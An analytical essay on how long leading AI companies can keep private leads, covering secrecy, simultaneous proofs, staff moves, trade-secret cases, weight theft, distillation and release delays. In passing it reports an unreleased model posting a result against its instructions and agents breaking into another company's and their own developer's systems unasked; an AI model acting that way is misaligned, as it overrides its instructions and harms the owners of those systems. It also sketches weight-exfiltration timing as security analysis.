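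On balance, the process record is the closest of the three to the case of an internally used model. It concerns organisations that profit from what they hide, face a few capable rivals and can keep it out of customers' hands. Premise 4 is therefore true of the usual argument from science, but using industry as the comparison instead does not support the idea that leads in AI will be long.

However, a one-year lead matters more in AI than in an industry that changes its processes once a decade, because an AI company may train several models in that time. If information leaks at the same speed in both industries, the AI company gets much further before its rivals find out. Kokotajlo made a similar assumption when he argued that leaks and spying would speed up much less than research.

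### Keeping the profit after losing the secret

An advantage can also last longer than the secret behind it. Bessen and Nuvolari's *Diffusing new technology without dissipating rents* describes three nineteenth-century cases in which firms shared new technology with competitors and still earned high profits for a decade or more. Such sharing contributed to major improvements in textile machinery, steam engines, and iron and steel.

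Their explanation is that the old technology stayed in use. Suppose the old method costs 10 per unit to run and the new one costs 6, plus 2 for the machinery. As long as the firms with the new method can't supply the whole market, the price stays at about 10, because buyers still need the old producers. Every firm with the new method earns

10 − 6 − 2 = 2

per unit, even though its rivals know exactly how the method works. Once there is enough new machinery to supply everyone, competition pushes the price down to 8 and the extra profit disappears. In the nineteenth century, a common bottleneck was the shortage of people who could build and run the new machines.

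In AI, the bottleneck could be chips. If a rival learns the leader's method but can't get enough computing power to serve the leader's customers, the leader can keep earning from the method. This weakens the case for secrecy, since a company whose competitors lack chips has less to lose from a leak. It also means that records of how fast knowledge spread will understate how long some firms stayed ahead in the market. But the nineteenth-century firms profited from an advantage over producers with older machines, and the economic model assumes many competing sellers, so it doesn't cover one firm staying ahead of its closest technical rival, which is what a private lead means.

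### What private use changes

Private use does not stop anyone else from finding the same thing, but it does remove a reason to disclose.

How much longer the secret then lasts depends on what else could end it. Suppose that voluntary disclosure, independent discovery and leaks each happen at a constant rate per month, d, r and l, and that none of them affects the others. The average length of the secret is

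1 / (d + r + l)

If disclosure alone would end a secret after six months on average, and rediscovery and leaks would each take twelve, the secret lasts 1 / (1/6 + 1/12 + 1/12) = 3 months on average. If private use removes the wish to disclose, the disclosure rate d falls to zero and the average doubles to six months.

Now suppose that competition is much stronger and rediscovery takes only one month on average. The secret lasts 24 days with disclosure and about 28 without. The holder has the same reason to keep quiet as before, but doing so now extends the secret by only about four days. These rates are invented, but they show why the same behaviour could produce long secrets in a neglected field and short ones in a crowded field.

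Each month of secrecy is still worth more to a holder who can use the secret, however crowded the field.

AI may also raise the rate of rediscovery, because rivals and outsiders can now search with models of their own. Hall reports in *AI helped produce two proofs for the same cryptography problem* that in July 2026 a doctoral student at MIT and two cryptographers at the University of California used the same OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, in different ways to produce proofs for the same problem. If a result has a 10 percent chance of being rediscovered each year, it has an even chance of lasting six and a half years before someone else finds it. If searching becomes ten times as fast, that period shrinks to about eight months.

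An AI company can also publish a theorem that its unreleased model proved and take the credit without releasing the model. In November 2026 two companies did this with the same theorem on the same day. Tartaglia lacked this option because he could not prove that he had the rule for the cubic without giving rivals a clue to it.

### The proofs of VP ≠ VNP

The theorem concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. Their definitions look almost the same, but there is a fast way to calculate the determinant and nobody had found one for the permanent. In the late 1970s the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured that no method using only additions and multiplications can calculate the permanent of an n-by-n table in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. Researchers came to regard proving this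 as an easier problem to try before the more famous question of whether P equals NP.

On 23 November Anthropic released a proof of Valiant's conjecture, and OpenAI released another later that day. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, gives the number of steps that each company proved to be necessary, where c stands for some positive constant:

- Anthropic: at least exp(c (log n)^(4/3))
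- OpenAI: at least exp(c (log n)^(5/4))

Both are enough. A fixed power nᵏ equals exp(k log n), and (log n)^(4/3) eventually outgrows k log n for every k, because it equals log n times (log n)^(1/3), and that factor eventually exceeds any fixed k. The same holds for 5/4, with a factor of (log n)^(1/4). Anthropic's result is stronger because 4/3 is larger than 5/4.

According to a Chinese news report, *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026), the releases were about four hours apart, and Anthropic used an internal research version of Claude. The proofs share some ideas but differ at some key steps. Aaronson's first impression was that both compress the problem in some way and then use diagonalisation, an old technique for constructing an object that differs from everything on a list.

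OpenAI probably did not derive its proof from Anthropic's. Four hours is very little time to rework a paper and its computer-checked version, and a company that had read the stronger result would have had little reason to publish a weaker one. This looks like a true multiple discovery on a problem that had been open for more than forty years.

The time between the two discoveries is much harder to establish. The release dates show only that both companies had a proof by the evening of 23 November. Anthropic could have found its proof in October and spent a month checking it, or OpenAI could have had one first and waited. If a company publishes a finished proof as soon as it hears that a rival is about to publish, the two releases will fall on the same day even if the discoveries were far apart.

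There is some reason to suspect this, because it was the second such coincidence in a month. On 26 October, both companies announced that their models had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 27-year-old conjecture about how slow any method for certain logic problems must be (Novaknown, *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI*, 2026). If each company released each proof on a random day within the same three months, the two release dates for a given result would match about one time in 90. Two matches among four major results would then happen less than once in a thousand. The three months and the choice of four results are arbitrary, but the odds are long enough to suggest that the dates were connected. The simplest explanation is a race to publish.

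The coincidence is even weaker evidence of how the two unreleased models compare. Both companies' systems could solve the problem, but a strong model might have done it in an afternoon while a weaker one needed weeks and a hundred times the computing power. We can't tell from the release dates how much effort each solution took. Proofs are also unusual because a computer can check every step, so a model that matches its rival at proving theorems could be well behind at deciding which training method to try next.

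Other results that autumn had only one known discoverer. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. The proof has 17.4 million lines of computer-checked code. Four days after that post, OpenAI proved that the fastest way to multiply two large n-by-n tables of numbers takes about n^(9/4) steps (Aaronson, *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, 2026). OpenAI had proved on 6 October that this speed was possible, so competitors had seven weeks to prove that nothing faster was before OpenAI did so itself. It is unknown whether anyone at Anthropic tried, and counts of discoveries usually leave out unsuccessful attempts.

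In an earlier case, OpenAI disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Alpöge then tested whether Anthropic's Mythos model could do the same. Mowshowitz's *AI #170* reports that it could, sometimes with OpenAI's argument and sometimes with a different one. Knowing that the conjecture was false may have helped, but OpenAI's lead still came at least partly from having tried the problem first. A list of who proved what first would have placed Anthropic behind on a problem its model could solve.

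### How far apart the leading companies are

In February, the AI Futures Project estimated that the top American companies were 0 to 2 months apart. The autumn's mathematical results fit that estimate, but the same-day proofs cannot narrow it, because they are consistent with both no gap and a two-month gap that the leader spent checking its work.

Comparing released models has a similar weakness. Suppose one company finishes a model in January and releases it in April, while its rival finishes an equally good one in March and releases it at once. Outsiders see the rival a month ahead when it is really two months behind. In general,

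visible gap = real gap + follower's holding time − leader's holding time

Here the result is 2 + 0 − 3 = −1 month. The more a company uses its models privately before release, the less anyone can learn about its lead from the public record. Evaluators with access to one company's unreleased models can correct for this at that company, but to measure the gap between it and its rivals, they need access to the rivals' unreleased models too.

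If the real gap is anywhere near two months, leaks that take a year, as they did among Mansfield's 1980s manufacturers, are too slow to be the main threat to a lead in AI. A rival would catch up through its own research long before the leader's methods leaked to it. Leaks would matter most to companies further behind, or to the closest rivals if secrets leak from AI companies much faster than they did from those manufacturers.

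## How a secret gets out when nothing has been released

If an AI company keeps a model unreleased, rivals can't learn its secrets by training their own models on the model's answers. But secrets can still get out when staff change jobs, intruders copy files, or people talk about their work. The route affects whether the theory, the recipe or the weights get out.

### Staff who change jobs

An engineer who has helped to train a large model knows which methods worked, roughly which settings to use and which promising ideas failed after months of work. A new employer can use that knowledge to avoid repeating the failures. The engineer can't memorise the weights, since a large model may consist of a trillion numbers. Few people know how the whole model was trained either, because companies divide the work between teams. A group that leaves together for one competitor therefore takes more knowledge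 with it than any single member could.

Companies in many places guard against this with non-compete agreements, in which employees promise not to work for a competitor for some time after they leave. California, where most of the leading American AI companies are based, does not enforce them. Its statute voids every contract that restrains anyone "from engaging in a lawful profession, trade or business". The San Francisco Fed, part of the US central bank, traces the rule largely to historical accident. Most other states enforce non-competes to protect employers' trade secrets, according to Vanderbilt Law School.

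Gilson (1999), in *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts*, compared Silicon Valley with Route 128, the technology district around Boston. He argued that California's rule against enforcing non-compete agreements encourages people to move quickly between employers and into start-ups, while Massachusetts law discouraged it. People take knowledge with them when they move, so companies in Silicon Valley learn from one another whether they want to or not. Each would prefer to keep its own staff, but all of them gain from hiring from the others. A company with a private lead benefits least, since it has the most to lose when staff leave and the least to learn from new hires.

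It is harder to say how much of the movement the law causes. According to the Cato Institute's *Should Noncompetes Be Enforced?*, a man working in California's computer industry was 56 percent more likely to change jobs in a given month than the average Californian. Both groups live under the same law, so the figure is better evidence about the industry than about non-competes. Managers who had worked on both coasts noticed as early as 1981 that people changed jobs more often in California. This is the right comparison, but it rests only on the managers' impressions.

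An engineer in San Francisco can resign and start at a competitor within days, but employers elsewhere can make a departing researcher wait. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind held some of its staff in Britain to non-competes of up to a year, and paid some of them while they waited. If the top companies are no more than two months apart, a year's wait is longer than the lead itself, and much of what the researcher remembers will be out of date by the end of it.

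Many researchers have moved between AI labs. In the summer of 2025, Meta hired a group of researchers from OpenAI for its new superintelligence lab and made one of them, Shengjia Zhao, its chief scientist. In January 2026, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, who had left OpenAI and helped found the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, went back to OpenAI. These moves don't prove that any secret changed hands, but researchers can't unlearn what works. Even if they never mention a former employer's methods, knowing those methods will help them choose better experiments.

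Withholding a model from release doesn't stop people who know how it works from telling others. A company could share that knowledge with fewer people, but research suffers when colleagues can't discuss it. Kokotajlo thought progress in AI comes largely from rare, talented people talking to each other face to face. If he is right, limiting each researcher to part of the knowledge protects the lead but slows the work that created it.

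### What a trade-secret lawsuit can stop

California companies can still sue over trade secrets, meaning confidential information that is valuable because competitors don't have it. An engineer may take general skill to a new job but not the old employer's source code. But much of a recipe falls somewhere between general skill and source code.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued OpenAI in September 2025, complaining that employees who left for OpenAI had taken source code and other confidential information. Judge Rita Lin dismissed that version in February 2026. The amended complaint, as Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026) recounts, focused on a presentation that Xuechen Li, a former senior engineer at xAI, gave while OpenAI was recruiting Li. xAI argued that OpenAI was behind in reinforcement learning and in the later stages of training,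 which Li understood, and wanted secrets connected with xAI's Grok 4 model.

Lin dismissed the case for good in June. She found xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to reveal anything confidential, or that OpenAI's engineers knew Li might have done so. She wrote that employers routinely ask candidates about their previous work, and that they would risk liability each time if a court could infer wrongdoing from the question. OpenAI says that Li never worked there and that it never acquired xAI's secrets. xAI is suing Li separately, and Li denies wrongdoing.

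xAI couldn't make a case that OpenAI had learned anything useful, but the ruling leaves open whether it had. The ruling makes clear that companies may talk at length with competitors' engineers about the engineers' work, even if they never hire them. The suit failed after nine months. A company that won after that long might collect damages, but its rival would have had the information for several times as long as the probable gap between the leading companies.

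### Stolen documents

The main criminal case concerns Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer. He uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential information from Google's network to his personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023, according to VOA's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). During that period he was negotiating to become chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, and he later founded his own company. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

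The documents he took described the chips, other hardware and software that let Google's data centres train large models. They included chip blueprints meant to give Google an edge over Amazon and Microsoft, but neither a model nor the recipe for training one. Anyone who wanted to use them would still have had to raise money, make the chips and hire engineers, so turning the documents into a competing model would have taken years.

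A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria upheld the theft convictions but threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not shown that Ding intended or knew that the theft would benefit China's government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). Each trade-secret count carried up to ten years in prison. In September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year and ordered him to pay a $2,500 fine and almost $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Ding is appealing.

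In October the US government added sanctions against Ding's company, and against the Chinese investment firm MiraclePlus and three entities connected with it. Sanctions may make foreign backers more careful, but these came more than three years after Ding took the last of the documents.

The ruling in August described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Yet Ding copied documents for about a year, and in December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned from Google, he could still download the whole collection to his own computer. That is worrying for anyone with a secret to protect, because a well-organised spy would presumably have done better.

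### Stolen weights

Weights are much larger than documents but quick to copy. Suppose a model has a trillion numbers and each takes up one byte. Over a connection that carries a billion bits a second, copying them takes

8 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁹ = 8,000 seconds

or a little over two hours. One defence is to limit how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. At a million bits a second the same copy takes about three months, which leaves much more time to notice it.

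A thief with the weights can run as many copies of the model as his chips allow, train it further and remove its safeguards. He can also see everything it produces, including reasoning that the developer would hide from customers. He doesn't get the training data, the methods or the record of failed experiments, so he can't simply repeat the process to make the next model.

In the worked example of leads, a rival that could use the leader's model immediately was three months behind instead of six. A rival that steals the model gets the same benefit if it can run it as widely as the leader does. It has the leader's best model until the leader finishes a better one, then falls behind again unless it steals that one too.

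A model can be stolen before it is released. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* notes that a company can end the risks of public access or internal use by switching the model off, but someone can steal the weights for as long as they exist. The essay adds that keeping a model's existence secret gives some protection, since nobody plans to steal a model they haven't heard of. Heavy internal use weakens that protection, because more employees know about the model and more machines hold a copy.

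Withholding a model from release prevents distillation, but Delaney and Acharya (2025) argue in *The Hidden AI Frontier* that it also makes theft more attractive. A government that waits for a release before stealing the model will always be months behind, so to match the best American companies it has to steal the models they are still using in private. The bigger the gap between private and public models, the more the private ones are worth stealing.

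Outsiders can't easily judge how well the companies would resist theft. In 2024 RAND set out five levels of security for AI developers. The lowest stops amateur hackers, and the highest should withstand the most capable attackers in the world, with protections comparable to those for nuclear weapons. In 2025 Google stated that it had aligned Gemini 2.5, a model it sold, with level 2, which is roughly enough to stop a professional hacker making a moderate effort. If companies guarded their private models no better, a determined intelligence agency could probably have taken them.

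Delaney and Acharya think Level 5 would cost too much for any one company. The strictest measures, such as networks with no outside connection, would also slow research and put off talented staff. So a company has to give up some speed to protect its lead, and one that expects to be only weeks ahead has little reason to do so.

The breaches that have become public mostly exposed things other than model weights. In 2023 a hacker with no known link to a government got into OpenAI's internal communications and learned about how its researchers design models, which is part of a recipe. In July 2025 a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models, although access doesn't provide a copy of the model. Weights could still have been stolen without the public knowing, because copying leaves the original in place and a company that discovers a theft has reasons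 to keep quiet about it.

The threat of theft also depends on who the rival is. An American company that ran a competitor's stolen model would have to hide it from its own staff, some of whom will eventually work for the competitor. A foreign government has much less to fear from an American court. Theft is therefore more likely to help one country catch up with another than to help the second-placed American company catch the first.

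### Distillation

Distillation trains a student model on a stronger teacher model's answers to questions, and it requires many answers. The student has different weights, and its developer learns little about how the teacher was made, but the student gains some of the teacher's abilities for much less than they cost to develop.

On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026). Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July, according to the Reuters story *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (November 2026). Distillation is indeed common and not in itself illegal. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of use restrict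 customers from using it to build competing models, so a company that does this can break its contract.

Reuters also found disagreement about how much distillation matters. An unnamed American official said that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Both sides have an interest in their answer, and neither government has published an estimate of what Chinese models would score without distillation or a way to calculate one.

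For a private lead, timing matters more than the size of the effect. Someone who distils a released model can start only on the day of release. If the leader keeps a finished model to itself for h months and distillation then takes m months, the copy arrives

h + m

months after the original. With three months of private use and two of distillation, the copy is five months late, and the leader may have trained something better by then. Even if distillation were instantaneous and perfect, the follower would still be three months behind. It can therefore close the gap to the public models without touching the private lead.

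Keeping a model private doesn't fully protect it from being copied. Whoever found the leaked access to xAI's models could have questioned them and collected the answers until xAI cut the access off. Companies also publish some of their unreleased models' output, such as mathematical proofs, but a few proofs are far too little material to teach another model much. A rival is more likely to copy a private model indirectly. If a company trains its public model on answers from a stronger private model, a rival that distils the public model gets a weaker form of the private model's abilities.

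### Talk, rumours and press reports

Rivals can learn from a rumour that something is possible, even though a rumour can't include a model's weights and rarely includes a whole recipe. Tartaglia found the rule for solving cubic equations knowing only that it could be done.

In November 2023 Reuters reported that OpenAI had a project called Q* that could solve some mathematical problems, and that some of its staff considered it a breakthrough. About ten months later OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, without disclosing how it had trained the model. DeepSeek published a method for training a comparable one four months after that. The Reuters report described no method, but a competitor could still learn from it that people at OpenAI thought mathematical reasoning was worth pursuing. It is unknown whether any competitor changed its plans as a result.

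Such a hint can save a rival months of work. Suppose the rival has five research directions to choose from, only one of them works, and testing each takes two months. If it tries them one at a time in random order, it finds the right one after three attempts on average, or six months. If a rumour rules out three of the wrong directions, the average falls to one and a half attempts, or three months. A report that names the right one reduces it to two months. The rival still has to make the method work, but it spends much less time on directions that fail.

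Hints matter even more when the rival doubts that any of the five will work, because without a hint it might give up. A rumour can also reach every competitor within days, while an engineer takes their knowledge to one employer at a time.

Companies themselves reveal that they have a secret advance, sometimes while trying to reassure people. When Anthropic's Mythos Preview model turned out much better than the earlier trend implied, people asked whether AI had begun to improve itself. In a passage quoted in *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, Anthropic answered that it could confidently attribute the gains it had identified to human research, done without significant help from the AI models of the time. It declined to describe the advance because the details were "research-sensitive".

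This statement is useful to a competitor because it suggests that much of the jump came from a specific advance that people can find without a better model than they already have. The public can't check the statement, and Anthropic had a reason to prefer this explanation to the more alarming one. But a rival that believed it would know the advance was worth looking for.

AI agents can also disclose things their developer wanted to keep private. For example, an unreleased OpenAI model posted a research result publicly against its instructions.

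### Secrecy in practice

Anthropic's dealings with METR show most clearly what an AI company thinks would help its rivals. In early 2026, METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report and read five passages missing from the public version, along with a private document about the evidence.

When METR later assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company shared a private version of its August 2026 risk report and what METR called extensive other non-public data. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from what METR published. METR could freely give its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

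METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made cuts, and whether important findings depended on them. It therefore published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Some of the missing evidence was hard to describe, because a clear description would have revealed what Anthropic wanted to hide. METR also noted that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

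Anthropic's stated reason may not be the only one, since a company can also want to hide evidence that is embarrassing or would invite regulation. But METR's conclusions were not flattering, and Anthropic let them stand. The stated reason is also plausible, because evidence about why research has sped up is likely to include which tools and ways of working helped, and a rival could copy those without stealing any code.

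Under this arrangement, the public learns roughly how fast Anthropic is moving, and therefore that such speed is possible, but only the company and a few evaluators know what explains the lead. Including evaluators means more people know something valuable, but they are a small group whose reputation depends on keeping confidences.

### Whether leaks speed up along with research

Kokotajlo's 2019 forecast depended on his claim that leaks and successful spying would speed up much less than research. He reasoned that people would be much the same, working in companies and governments like today's and using more or less the same internet. He said he was not particularly confident and wanted someone to examine the question in depth.

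Suppose the leader gains 3 units of capability a month and the rival gains 2, and occasionally a leak gives the rival everything the leader has. Each leak cuts the lead to zero, after which it grows again by 1 unit a month.

| Speed of research | Complete leaks | Leader's capability lead just before a leak | Time the rival would need to cover it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | One every 12 months | 12 units | 6 months |
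| Ten times today's | One every 12 months | 120 units | 6 months |
| Ten times today's | One every 1.2 months | 12 units | 18 days |

If Kokotajlo was right, faster research makes the capability lead ten times as large and doesn't change the time lead. If leaks speed up as much as research does, the capability lead stays the same and the time lead almost disappears. The calculation also shows that each leak in the second row gives away ten times as much as one in the first, which his claim doesn't address, so leaks can become more damaging without becoming more frequent.

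His claim holds up best for staff who change jobs. Making research ten times faster doesn't make people change jobs ten times as often. A waiting period between jobs also becomes more effective, because a researcher who sits out a year at that speed returns with knowledge as outdated as ten-year-old knowledge is today. If AI takes over more of the research, fewer people may understand the whole recipe. The knowledge is then in code, experiment logs and the notes that AI agents leave for one another, where an intruder can copy it.

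AI agents could make secrets easier to steal. Breaking into a computer system used to take skilled people, who are scarce, but in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems and OpenAI's own research infrastructure without anyone asking them to. A government with similar agents could look for weaknesses at every AI company day and night. Kokotajlo wrote that new technology might make spying easier or harder, and defenders can use the same models to find and repair weaknesses first. Companies seldom disclose attempted thefts, so outsiders can't tell whether attackers or defenders are gaining.

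Kokotajlo argues that a lead can survive spying, because Soviet spies worked inside the Manhattan Project and the Soviet Union still took four more years to build its first atomic bomb. But the Soviet Union also had to produce its own plutonium, which a stolen design doesn't provide. Someone who steals a recipe for an AI model also needs chips, data and months of work to train it, but someone who steals the weights can use the model as soon as they have enough chips to run it, which is far fewer than it took to train.

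His other example is England, which passed laws to keep its early industrial technology from spreading abroad. The laws failed because people smuggled out blueprints and expertise. He replied that whole economies leak much more than AI projects do. A company is easier to guard than a country, but England could at least try to stop its skilled workers from leaving for competitors, and California law doesn't allow an AI company to do that.

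| Route | Theory | Recipe | Weights | How soon it can help a rival | Does withholding release stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff who change jobs | Yes | In part, more if a team moves together | No | Within weeks in California, up to a year later under some non-competes | No |
| Stolen documents and messages | Yes | Often a large part | No | Months or years, since the rival must still build what they describe | No |
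| Stolen weights | Only what the model can explain | Very little | Yes | Within days, if the thief has enough chips | No, and it makes them more worth stealing |
| Distillation | Only what the answers explain | Very little | No, the copy has weights of its own | After release, plus the time to collect answers and train | Yes, unless someone leaks access |
| Talk, rumours and press reports | That it exists, and sometimes all of it | Hints about what to try | No | Within days, though the rival must do the research | No |

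## Why companies release models, and how long they hold them back

A company has less reason to hurry a model's release than a scientist has to hurry publication. The company loses sales while it waits, but it can use the model in the meantime, whereas a scientist who delays can permanently lose the credit. In 2026 the leading companies kept several of their strongest models private for at least a month or two, and Anthropic had one that it did not plan to release. The companies mostly cited safety, although a company that also wanted to stay ahead could have given the same reasons.

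### What a company loses by waiting

A company that withholds its newest model still sells its older ones, so it loses only the extra amount that customers would have paid for something better, which is much less than its total income. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). If a new model would have added $150 million a week, an invented figure, holding it back for six weeks would have cost $900 million, or about 5 percent of the quarter's revenue.

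Holding a model back costs a company more once a rival sells something better, because customers can switch. Anthropic's quarterly growth fell from about 144 percent to 47 percent in the third quarter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's investor prospectus, attributes part of this drop to a period when its models compared poorly with its rivals'. Customers disliked several versions of Claude Opus, and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. For much of that quarter, Anthropic's staff were using a stronger model that customers could not buy.

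It is hard to say how much of the slowdown a release would have prevented, because Astra came out with only four weeks of the quarter left and demand may dip in the summer. Customers clearly had alternatives, though. Price cuts on new versions and negotiated discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

A rival's release affects a company a little like a rival's publication affects a scientist, except that the company can still sell its model after coming second. Until a rival releases something better, the company loses little by holding back its newest model.

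A shortage of computing power can be a reason to release a model or to keep it private. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, which it blamed mainly on computing bought under short-term commitments, at a much higher price than it pays under its multi-year deals. If a company in that position gives its researchers more chips to run a private model, it must either serve fewer customers or rent replacements at the short-term price. But releasing a large model to millions of people also takes chips, so a shortage can also be a reason to keep the model for the few hundred researchers who get the most out of it.

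Recruitment can also be a reason either to release a model or to keep it private. Some researchers want other people to see and use what they build, while others will join a company because that is the only way to work with its private model.

### Whether investors would pay for hoarding

Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that a need for money would not force a company to sell innovations it could hoard, because investors tolerate years of losses. But in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he listed lost income among the things that could shorten a lead, since competitors that sell their innovations might overtake a company that hoards them.

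Anthropic's accounts support him over a year or two. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, and its operating expenses for the quarter were $17.5 billion. If it had stopped selling anything and kept spending at the same rate, the money would have lasted

146.6 ÷ 17.5 ≈ 8.4 quarters

or just over two years. OpenAI's investors have put up with much larger losses. The Next Web reported in November 2026 that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, so its revenue covered a little less than half of its costs.

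Over a longer period, the same accounts are evidence against his view. Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. That is six times the money it has available, and about thirteen years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. It can pay only if its sales keep growing fast or investors put in much more.

Neither company is a real test of his claim, because both sell nearly everything they can. Investors accept the losses partly because they can see the sales, and Anthropic's revenue was twelve times what it had been a year earlier. A company that sold nothing would have to persuade them some other way. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had reportedly raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without a product, enough to cover about sixteen days of Anthropic's expenses in the third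 quarter of 2026.

So a leading company can easily afford to withhold its newest model, but it probably can't afford to withhold all of them for long.

Public shareholders may be less patient than private investors. In early September, as OpenAI and Anthropic prepared to go public, Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) described them as trying to convince Wall Street that they were growing fast and governments that their models were safe. Anthropic has since gone public, but its founders hold a special class of shares that, in Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, will let them largely run the company indefinitely. Shareholders who want faster releases can sell, which would make it harder for Anthropic to raise money, but they can't outvote the founders.

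### Reasons to hold a model back

Private use speeds up a company's research, and a release lets rivals buy some of the same help or distil the model. Anthropic evidently puts a high value on the research. In Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus, Anthropic makes "closing the loop", or using AI to improve AI, the core of its business plan and warns that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. A company that believes this should be willing to give up some sales for a few more months of exclusive use of its best model. But it still has to pay for chips, which is a reason to keep selling its other models.

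OpenAI said it delayed Astra for safety reasons. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that the company slowed the release because it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" threshold in its own rules for dangerous abilities. On 1 September OpenAI announced that the model had reached that threshold in cybersecurity. It still planned to release Astra broadly, but to limit its most powerful cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers at first.

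Anthropic made a similar division with two models that have identical weights. Fable 5 has extra filters that block dangerous requests, while Mythos 5 has fewer and is available by invitation only. A company can therefore sell most of a model's abilities while keeping the most sensitive ones for itself and a few partners, so rivals may not be able to buy everything a released model can do.

Governments have also delayed releases. In June 2026 the White House asked OpenAI to hold back the broad rollout of GPT-5.6, which OpenAI then released in stages. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a memo that a limited rollout was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). A similar directive had forced Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's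 tech allies* (2026). Mythos returned on a limited basis after the commerce secretary wrote that the company's work with the government had made significant progress. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, objected that such restrictions undercut the administration's strategy to win the AI race.

A developer can keep using a model after its customers lose access to it. A government that restricts only releases therefore prolongs the developer's private use, whether or not it intends to.

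### How long companies have held their models

Outsiders usually know when a company released a model but not when its staff began to use it. They can only work out the minimum time the company held it back, by counting from the earliest date the model is known to have existed.

On 7 April, Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) describing Claude Mythos Preview and the tests run on it. Anthropic's staff had apparently had the model for at least six weeks by then. Even then, only selected partners got access, so that they could fix weaknesses in important software before attackers found them. The general public had to wait for Fable 5.

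OpenAI restricted its researchers' use of Astra from 7 August. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) gives the model's release date as 3 September, 27 days later. OpenAI was still training Astra-class models in August, though, so some of that time was ordinary development.

| Model | Earliest evidence of private use | First outside access | Held for at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | About six weeks before its announcement | 7 April 2026, for selected partners | 6 weeks, and longer for the public |
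| Anthropic's "Model 2" | Mid-July 2026 | None planned as of 14 August | A month by then, with no end date |
| GPT-6 Astra | Early August 2026 | 3 September 2026 | Nearly 4 weeks |
| OpenAI's mathematics model | September 2026 | Still unreleased on 24 November | Nearly 8 weeks |

These minimums are about as long as the gap between the leading American companies, which is up to two months. Holding a model until a competitor is about to match it would produce delays of about this length, but the safety reviews could explain them just as well. Four models are too few to tell which explanation is right, and people heard about these four because they were unusual.

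Long delays before release are not new. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later, in March 2023, when it had no close rival. Competition may have shortened these delays since then, even though companies now benefit far more from using their models privately.

### Models that may never come out

In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed two unreleased models in a risk report. Model 1 was much like the Mythos models, and the company did not expect to use it widely. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Model 2 was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and that staff were using it heavily to write software, do other engineering work and generate training data.

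How far ahead Model 2 was depends on the test. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report*, his review of the document, that it was only 1.5 points ahead on the AECI, Anthropic's index of general ability, which he estimates is about a month of progress. But on a test of how well models could stand in for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8 percent, against 50.3 percent for Mythos 5 and 54.8 percent for Mythos Preview. Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic left out some general training because it wanted the model for internal work. If he is right, comparing a company's private and public models on general benchmarks will understate the private model's value to the company's research.

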